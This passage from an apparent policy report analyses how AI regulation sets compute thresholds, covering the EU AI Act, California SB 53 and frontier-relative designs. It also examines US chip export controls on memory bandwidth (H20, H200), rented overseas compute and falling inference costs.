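The capability-indexed design also needs to hold each model to the threshold for its training date, because a model trained two years ago with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't become more capable when the threshold falls to 1.1 × 10²⁴. The design is then equivalent to a fixed threshold in effective compute, and it depends just as heavily on an uncertain estimate of efficiency. It would also cover many more developers.

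The threshold may eventually need to stop falling. Erben and colleagues note that an ability can become less risky as society adapts to it, for instance by using other AI systems to help defend against it. This is plausible for abilities that exploit software flaws, which companies can repair, but less plausible for those involving biological weapons.

### Covering a steady number of models

Frontier-relative thresholds are attractive mainly because they keep the regulator's workload manageable. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, the rules cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's training compute. Kumar and Manning use the same simulation as for fixed thresholds to forecast how many new models this would cover each year from 2025 to 2028.

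| Minimum share of the largest run | Median models per year | 90 per cent intervals, lowest to highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| About a third (half an order of magnitude) | 6 to 8 | 2 to 17 |
| A tenth (one order) | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |
| About a thirtieth (one and a half orders) | 20 to 24 | 11 to 55 |

The medians barely change over the four years, whereas the number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP more than doubles. A rough calculation shows why. In the simulation, models within a factor of 10 of the largest run use about 90 per cent of training compute, and the largest run alone typically uses about 16 per cent. If the sizes of these models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is 0.39 times as large as the largest. The expected number is then

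0.90 / (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14

None of these terms depends on the year, so the steady count largely follows from the assumptions. Historical data give it some independent support. The number of models within a factor of 10 of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11 in the years 2020 to 2023, which shows no clear trend even though training runs grew vastly larger.

The number of models above such a threshold would rise if the leading developers stopped scaling up. Kumar and Manning put the largest run of 2024 at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than their figure for 2023. Their median count for 2024 is 31 models, twice as many as in later years, because other developers had time to catch up.

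Erben and colleagues recommend a similar approach based on rank. The regulator would first decide how many models it can examine properly in each period (they suggest the 10 to 20 most advanced), then set the threshold to select roughly that many, allowing for growth before the next review. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold reviewed every six months has to allow for a doubling. If the fifteenth-largest run today used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the fifteenth-largest in six months would use about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

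The regulator would also consider test results in the reviews, and would raise the threshold if models above it consistently posed little risk. The study suggests reviews twice a year, though it also tentatively favours a permanent expert body that could act between them. Such a body would build up expertise and could respond to a sudden breakthrough, but developers would have less warning of changes to the threshold.

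For Europe, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP now. This is close to what a frontier-relative rule would give. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the largest run in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act's threshold was a fifth of that. Applying the same ratio to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 gives 10²⁶ FLOP.

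When the experts were writing, the higher figure would probably have covered fewer than the target of 10 to 20 models, since Epoch AI had estimates above it for only two. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 17 more models will cross it in 2026, which is much closer to the target.

A more serious problem is that the models trained with the most compute may not be the most capable. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds would fail if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with post-training that used little compute, but they saw no sign of this. Two months after the experts finished, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is just over a tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute and well under a third, so a narrow frontier-relative threshold would have missed one of the best models of the year.

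### The European Commission's review

Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the Commission the power and the duty to change the European threshold. The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend it "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, official text as of July 2026). A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law, without needing a new one. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

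The article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons to change the threshold. Algorithmic improvements favour lowering it, but more efficient hardware favours raising it, because cheaper operations bring more developers above the existing figure. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This definition and the phrase "state of the art" both suggest that the threshold is meant to track the frontier, in which case it should go up.

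France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

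A year of discussion produced no new threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed the threshold review among the Commission's priorities, based on an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

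The EU then amended the AI Act itself in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The law firm summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the systemic-risk threshold. The official text still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It is unclear whether the Commission has prepared an amendment since then.

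Limited staffing makes the delay a bigger problem. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That would be more than two people per model with 15 new models a year, but fewer than one with 48, Kumar and Manning's median forecast for new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028.

However, raising the threshold would make the Commission rely more on its power to designate dangerous models below it, and designation has not been a priority. If the Commission raises the threshold before it has a working designation process, efficient models such as DeepSeek-R1 will be even further from being covered by the rules than they are now.

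### California's yearly review

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, recommends that lawmakers decide what a threshold is for before choosing the figure. It also recommends that they create, from the start, a way to update the figure or replace the metric.

SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report came out, includes such a process. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour plain training compute over effective compute.

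The department is supposed to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier, so its reviews will tend to raise the threshold as training runs grow. A higher threshold would exempt more of the models behind the frontier that the legislature warned about in the law's findings, and California cannot designate them individually.

The department also cannot change the figure itself. The legislature has to pass an amendment, and if that takes a year, the largest training runs will have grown about fivefold by then. A change in California alone would leave developers facing a different threshold in New York and Illinois.

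### Indexing to open-weight models

The Biden administration adopted the fourth design in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. The framework restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose parameters were already published (open-weight models), as well as closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

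The exemption made sense for an export control, because stopping a company from sending a closed model abroad achieves little if a foreign buyer can download an open model that is at least as good. The control therefore has the most effect before open models catch up, which takes roughly four to seven months by recent estimates.

How far a threshold moves depends on how the rule measures "powerful". Suppose it uses training compute, and xAI publishes the parameters of a model like Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The threshold would rise more than fourfold, and companies could export any closed model trained with less compute, even one much more capable than the published model. Comparing models by test results would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to choose the tests.

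The same design would work badly for safety duties. If an open-weight model can help someone make a weapon, a closed model with the same ability can still do harm, and its developer can still monitor users and refuse dangerous requests. Dropping those safeguards would make the ability easier to obtain for people who cannot run a large model themselves. A company could also free its own closed models and its competitors from regulation by publishing the weights of one strong model.

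### Objections to a moving threshold

The usual legal objection to moving thresholds is that companies need to know which rules apply before they invest. This matters because large training runs take two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, and developers plan them well in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds to help companies plan. A law could go further and apply the threshold in force when training starts, so that later changes don't affect a model already in training.

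The objection is much stronger against a falling threshold than a rising one, because a falling threshold may force a small company to pay for evaluations and security it did not budget for, while a rising one may leave a company with documents it no longer needs. This gives legislators a reason to pair a capability-indexed threshold with light duties, such as notification and a short set of tests, and reserve the expensive duties for models that do badly on those tests.

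A frontier-relative threshold has a different problem because regulators have to know the size of the largest run to set it. The largest run with a published estimate is Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the real frontier grew fivefold per year after that, it reached about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the published estimate and 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the projection.

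The Commission can fill some of this gap with the binding requests for information that Mondaq describes, but these don't extend to a company that offers no model in Europe. A threshold based on confidential figures can also reveal them. If it is set at exactly a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, anyone can multiply it by ten to work out how much compute the leading company used.

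Erben and colleagues also warn that leading developers could time their disclosures to influence the threshold. A company might announce an enormous training run to raise the threshold so that its smaller models escape the rules. They suggest using the overall growth trend instead of the single largest run. Averaging over several models would also help. If the regulator used the geometric mean of the five largest runs, a tenfold increase in one of them would multiply the threshold by only 10^(1/5), or about 1.6, and the published figure would no longer reveal any one company's compute.

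Better data do not solve the most important problem, which is that dangerous abilities drop out of scope faster when the threshold rises. Suppose the leading developer reaches a dangerous capability with ten times the threshold amount of compute. The requirement then falls by a factor g each year while the threshold rises by a factor f, so another developer could build the capability below the threshold after

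t = ln 10 / ln(g × f)

With a fixed threshold, f is 1, and t is 9 months if catch-up progress is 20x a year or 17 months if it is 5x. If the threshold rises fivefold a year, t falls to between 6 and 9 months. In that case, the regulator would learn about the capability from the leader and then, within a year, lose automatic oversight of others who could reproduce it.

Erben and colleagues accept that abilities will spread in this way, but they would lower the threshold only as a last resort, after trying other legal tools, because a lower one could bring in many older models. That is reasonable where a regulator can designate individual models and has the staff to find them. Where it cannot designate models, as in the three American states, a frontier-relative threshold should be paired with a second, lower one that carries light duties, so that the regulator at least knows who is training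 models that might have the older abilities.

### Regulating companies by size

Another option is to regulate the developer and focus less on the compute used for any one model. An entity-based trigger applies once a company passes a certain size, measured for example by revenue, spending on AI research or number of users. The company's duties then cover all its advanced models, including those it distils from other models or uses only internally.

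A revenue threshold avoids much of the difficulty of counting operations. A large developer remains under the rules when a new method cuts its training compute by a factor of ten, or when it shifts spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning or inference. Revenue is also relatively easy to check, because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors. California's revenue test includes a developer's affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid the heavier duties by moving a model into a small subsidiary.

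However, revenue can be a poor guide to AI capability. A new laboratory with billions from investors may train a leading model before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain with enormous revenue may only have fine-tuned a chatbot. Research spending better reflects what a laboratory does, and it includes the failed experiments and small trial runs that the European compute count leaves out. But regulators would need to define which spending on salaries, chips and data counts as AI research, and companies near the limit would have reason to classify some of it as something else.

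Better algorithms weaken financial thresholds too. If each year algorithms become 10 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, the cost of training a model with a given capability falls 14-fold a year. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $7 million in a year and $500,000 in two. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, though the company must have spent far more on staff, experiments and earlier models. A financial threshold high enough to exempt small businesses will eventually miss some developers of capable models.

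The American state laws gain little from an entity-based trigger, because revenue matters only once a developer has exceeded 10²⁶ operations. A law could instead cover any company that exceeds either a spending threshold or a compute threshold, provided it also trains general-purpose models above a low minimum, such as Europe's 10²³ FLOP. The spending threshold would keep large developers under the rules as their models became more efficient, and the compute threshold would add newcomers with very large training runs. The minimum would exclude large companies that don't train such models, such as a supermarket. A small company that cheaply reproduced a dangerous ability would still fall below both thresholds, and a regulator could catch it only by testing what its model can do.

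## Memory bandwidth and the design of chip export controls

Compute thresholds apply to models, while American export controls apply to the chips that developers need to train and run them. For several years, those controls judged a chip mainly by how fast it does arithmetic and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Those measures are right for training, but the speed at which a chip generates text often depends more on how fast it can read its own memory. A chip can therefore fall below the limits and still run models very well. This gap matters more now that longer inference makes models more capable.

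### Why generating text depends on memory

A chip stores a model's parameters in memory beside its arithmetic units and has to read each parameter before multiplying by it. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but it reads only 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If each parameter is one byte (8 bits), the chip can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one parameter.

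Generating a token needs only two of those operations. A language model can't start a token until it has the previous one, so with a single user the chip reads the whole model for every token. The chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. This kind of work is bandwidth-bound, meaning that memory bandwidth limits its speed and faster arithmetic would not help.

Training and prompt processing are usually limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, because all the tokens are available from the start and the chip can read a parameter once and apply it to thousands of them together.

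Operators can make text generation more like training by batching, which means answering many users at once. The chip then reads each parameter once and uses it for one new token in every conversation. With B conversations, each round of new tokens takes roughly

time = the larger of (model size / bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × B / arithmetic speed)

At one byte per parameter, the two terms are equal when

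B = arithmetic speed / (2 × bandwidth)

For the H100, that is about 295 conversations. Below that number, an extra user costs almost nothing, and above it, arithmetic is the limit.

### Comparing the H20 with the H100

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its rules in 2023. By its widely reported specifications, the H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, only 15 per cent of the H100's rate, but reads 4.0 trillion bytes a second, which is 19 per cent faster. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits takes up 70 GB and fits on either chip. For one user, the highest possible speeds are

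- H100: 3,350 GB per second / 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second
- H20: 4,000 GB per second / 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

The H20 loses this advantage as the batch grows, because its arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 conversations. The table applies the formula to short conversations and ignores practical losses, which would lower all the figures.

| Conversations at once | H100, total tokens per second | H20, total tokens per second |
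|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 |
| 64 | 3,060 | 2,110 |
| 256 | 12,250 | 2,110 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 conversations. It is also far faster at arithmetic-bound work. Processing a 10,000-token prompt takes at least 0.7 seconds on the H100, compared with 4.7 on the H20. Training the hypothetical model of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months would take about 3,900 H100s or 26,000 H20s, if both achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed.

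Long texts restore the H20's advantage. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, called the key-value cache, and the chip must reread them for each new token. Batching doesn't reduce this work, because users share the model's parameters but not their caches. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 50,000 tokens has a cache of about 8 GB at 8 bits. A server with eight H100s, each with 80 GB of memory, can hold 69 such conversations alongside the model and generate about 2,900 tokens a second. Eight H20s, with 96 GB each, can hold 85 conversations and generate about 3,500 tokens a second. The H20 is therefore faster even when the server is full. Long reasoning and agents both produce conversations of this length.

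Mixture-of-experts models also tend to make memory bandwidth more important. The tokens in a batch go to different parts of the network, so an operator needs a bigger batch to give each part enough work to keep the arithmetic units busy.

### How the rules changed what they measure

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls in October 2022. They combined two measures, processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The processing measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is

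TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. But the rule covered a chip only if its interconnect speed also reached 600 GB per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which have slower interconnects. DeepSeek used the H800 for V3.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised these limits a year later. It dropped interconnect speed and adopted performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could sell several small chips, each below the TPP limit, for a buyer to link together. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says the aim was to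 stop designers from engineering products to fall just below the thresholds.

Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to fall below the rule's limits. The lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, which over a chip area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. Nvidia cut most of the chip's arithmetic performance to reach these figures, but the rule did not require it to reduce memory bandwidth.

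In December 2024, BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). HBM is made of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor, and most leading AI chips depend on it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs saw adding HBM as a way to close potential loopholes. The control made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own fast inference chips, but it didn't cover memory already attached to a processor, so Chinese customers could still get plenty of HBM by buying H20s.

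That ended in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so high bandwidth could now bring a chip under control even if its arithmetic was slow. The policy lasted only a few months. The administration cleared the H20 for China about half a year before clearing the much stronger H200, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

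| Date | What BIS measured | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing performance and interconnect speed | 4,800 and 600 GB per second, both required |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | TPP of 4,800, or less for denser chips |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth of separately sold HBM | 2 GB per second per square millimetre |
| April 2025 | Memory and interconnect bandwidth | Those of the H20 |
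| January 2026 | TPP and total memory bandwidth | 21,000 and 6,500 GB per second |
| November 2026 | Combined TPP of chips in foreign data centres | 12 million |

### The January 2026 rule

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, as JD Supra (2026) reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bandwidth figure includes both HBM and ordinary memory, so a designer can't get under the limit by switching between them.

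These limits are just above the specifications of the chips the administration wanted to allow. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200's TPP and bandwidth, and the MI325X's arithmetic speed. The last column shows the highest single-user speed for the same 70 GB model.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 48 |
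| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 69 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | 86 |
| Limits for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 | 93 |

The H200 has 20 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H20 and nearly seven times the arithmetic throughput. Technical concerns about inference therefore cannot explain why the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 but opened the way to H200 sales nine months later. Its measurements of chip performance had improved, but it had also become much more willing to allow sales.

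The new BIS policy covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a chip to fit the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. The exporter also has to describe how the buyer will screen remote users, and cloud customers need permission to share model weights trained on the chips with undisclosed users.

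The volume limit may matter more than either technical limit. For each product, the combined TPP shipped to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received since the product went on sale. Developers can run separate copies of a model on separate servers, so a buyer who wants more inference capacity can buy more chips. A limit on the total restricts this far more than a limit on each chip. However, the American total is cumulative, so a product that sold well in its first years leaves room for large exports later, even if American customers have moved on to newer products.

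### Deliveries and data centres at the end of 2026

Washington approved the sale of far more chips under the new policy than reached China. House committee records show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). James reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, that August (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

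By then Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, was also an obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped licensed shipments of the H200 and related products. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no reason. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of these products to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, 10,000 H200s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, three times the European threshold.

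Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google, and pointed to about three gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in Malaysia. Under the rules at the time, an American chip in Malaysia could legally serve a Chinese customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this arrangement from 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Existing data centres had 90 days to obtain a licence if they wanted to keep serving such companies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts. It also adds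 licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Finally, it formally ends Biden's AI Diffusion Framework.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across linked ones. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, by a calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. At the usual assumption of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 750 chips perform

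750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in a year, just under the European threshold. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. The limit is therefore tight for anyone hoping to train a leading model on rented chips.

The limit is looser for inference, although BIS says it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models. A company that rents 700 chips at each of several unlinked data centres appears to stay below the limit. It can't easily combine them for one large training run, but it can run a separate copy of its model at each site. The limit also counts only arithmetic performance, not memory bandwidth. It would take more than 5,000 chips with the H20's specifications to reach 12 million TPP, and together they would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 750 H100s. The H20 seems to be outside the rule, because its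 arithmetic performance is below the 2023 limits.

### Do inference chips matter strategically?

The H20 is mainly good at running models, and few people would choose it for pre-training. People disagree about how much a rival gains from such chips, and whether refusing to sell them does more harm than good.

One reason to restrict chips with high memory bandwidth, such as the H20, is that reasoning models need a lot of bandwidth to write their long answers. Reinforcement learning needs it too, because the model has to generate many attempts during training. DeepSeek used H800s for R1. H20s have slightly faster memory, so they could probably have generated the attempts about as quickly, though they would have been much slower at updating the model. An export rule that treats "inference chips" as harmless therefore also helps a rival with part of training.

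Inference capacity also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Companies need this capacity to earn money from their models, and a government could use it to run thousands of agents at once. BIS says in the November rule that it wants to prevent uses such as cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development.

The main opposing argument comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told members of Congress in December 2026 that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). In his view, access to American chips will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would shield Chinese chipmakers from American competition, letting them grow stronger at home and then compete abroad. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion,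 since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. The administration accepted a version of the argument in January, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, predicts the opposite. He wrote in January that selling chips would boost China's domestic chip industry. Each man therefore claims that his preferred policy would hold back Chinese chipmakers.

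In the short run, the choice may affect Chinese chip output less than either of them suggests. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is operating at 98 per cent of capacity, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. It therefore has little room to increase output in response to Nvidia's exit from the market, and it will probably sell what it makes even if Nvidia returns. Over several years, guaranteed demand could persuade investors to pay for more factories, which supports Huang's argument. Those factories would still need advanced equipment, so controls on equipment would affect the outcome more. In June 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called such controls crucial.

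Beijing's policy is the bigger problem for the argument about dependence. Many Chinese companies clearly preferred Nvidia's chips, which still had an estimated 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research. But the Chinese government held back chips that Washington had approved for sale. American sales can't preserve a dependence that Beijing is determined to end, though they may slow the shift to Chinese chips while those remain worse.

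Critics of the controls also argue that shortages make Chinese engineers more efficient, and often cite DeepSeek-V3. A shortage does give engineers a stronger reason to save computation and memory. But companies with plenty of chips also want cheaper models, and they can adopt any method that DeepSeek publishes. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a company can build a strong model under the controls, but not that it would have built a weaker one with more chips.

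The case for treating inference chips as strategic is therefore strong, and the H20's design exposed a flaw in the 2023 rule. It is harder to say how much American influence a ban would sacrifice, but Beijing's conduct in 2026 suggests that the United States had less influence to lose than Huang claims.

### Does compute still constrain Chinese developers?

Chinese companies' efforts to get chips are the best evidence of a shortage. They rent computing capacity abroad on a large scale, and DeepSeek has faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to the Straits Times. Some buyers may be turning to smugglers. Reuters reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips.

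Company statements after the November rule suggest the same. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. These are forecasts rather than measured delays. Executives have reason to prepare investors for bad news but also to reassure them, so the admissions are still some evidence.

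Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system rivals one of Nvidia's leading systems on some measures, but it costs about $8 million and uses many scarce Chinese chips.

Beijing is causing some of the shortage by choosing not to admit the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. These chips have about the same arithmetic speed as the same number of H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about one million H100s in overseas data centres at the end of 2026. Beijing could replace more than half of that capacity by admitting the H200s.

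However, the best open-weight Chinese models were only about four to seven months behind the leading closed models in 2026. This suggests that the shortage was not crippling, but it could still be serious, because followers need less training compute than leaders. A small gap in test scores is also weak evidence of how many customers a company can serve.

The earlier estimates of catch-up progress allow a rough calculation of how long a loss of chips would delay a developer:

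delay in years = ln(compute without the loss / compute with it) / ln(g)

Overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing power, according to Wang. If g is between 5x and 20x a year, better methods would make up for losing all of it in about six to twelve weeks. The loss of future growth is more serious. The Institute for Progress expected overseas capacity to reach 2.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. If domestic capacity stayed constant, Chinese companies would then have less than half the compute they would have had without the rule, a delay of about three to six months.

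This is the delay in reaching a fixed capability, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime. Some Chinese companies would also suffer more than others. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in domestic data centres. He says start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from these larger rivals.

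## Cheaper AI and total demand for compute

A company that loses access to chips can make up part of the loss with better methods. If everyone adopts those methods, the world might need fewer chips overall, and spare ones would be easy to buy despite export rules. But people also find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper, so total demand for compute could rise instead.

### When efficiency raises total use

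In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheap enough for many more industries. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. If the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox.

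The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is constant, dividing the price by k multiplies the quantity people buy by kᵉ. Suppose that better methods let a chip complete g times as many tasks, and that sellers pass on the whole saving. The price of a task falls by a factor of g, so buyers want gᵉ times as many tasks, each of which takes 1/g as much compute:

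change in total compute = gᵉ / g = g^(e−1)

After a tenfold efficiency gain, total demand for compute rises to about 3.2 times its previous level (10^0.5) if the elasticity is 1.5, and falls to about half (10^(−0.3)) if it is 0.7. At an elasticity of 1, total demand stays the same.

Sellers may not pass on the whole saving, especially when chips are scarce. If a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the price only fivefold, total compute rises only if usage grows more than tenfold. That requires an elasticity e above 1.43, since 5ᵉ must be greater than 10.

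Cheaper chips don't change the number of operations each task takes. If chips deliver h times as many operations per dollar, total compute grows by a factor of hᵉ for any positive elasticity of demand e.

### How fast prices are falling

The Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 per year with a median of 50, is for the price per token at a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025. The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model generates, so a reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive per answer.

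Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The results for science and mathematics are firmer than the result for programming, which rests on only 19 models. Some of the fall came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To remove those effects, the team looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can sell, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year, their estimate of algorithmic progress in running models.

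Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference.

In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman also counted tokens, and found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached one level of performance on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of a newer OpenAI model, reached that level for 0.04 cents.

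Costs fell by 66 per cent a quarter (about 75x a year) when a model had just reached a new score, and by 32 per cent a quarter (about 5x a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early price drop comes from lower profit margins and saves no compute. Efficiency and competition probably both contributed to OpenAI's 80 per cent price cut for Luna in July 2026. The company credited more efficient systems, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models.

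Across the market as a whole, the price of a given level of capability has fallen much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted posted prices per token for each model's capability and found a fall of about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models selling at similar prices, and all of it occurred in 2025.

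An August version of Zhu's paper also reported a result for the price per completed task, but he withdrew it in November because the data could not show whether that price had risen or fallen. He had token counts from only one point in the summer of 2026 and applied them to every earlier month. His data covered 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

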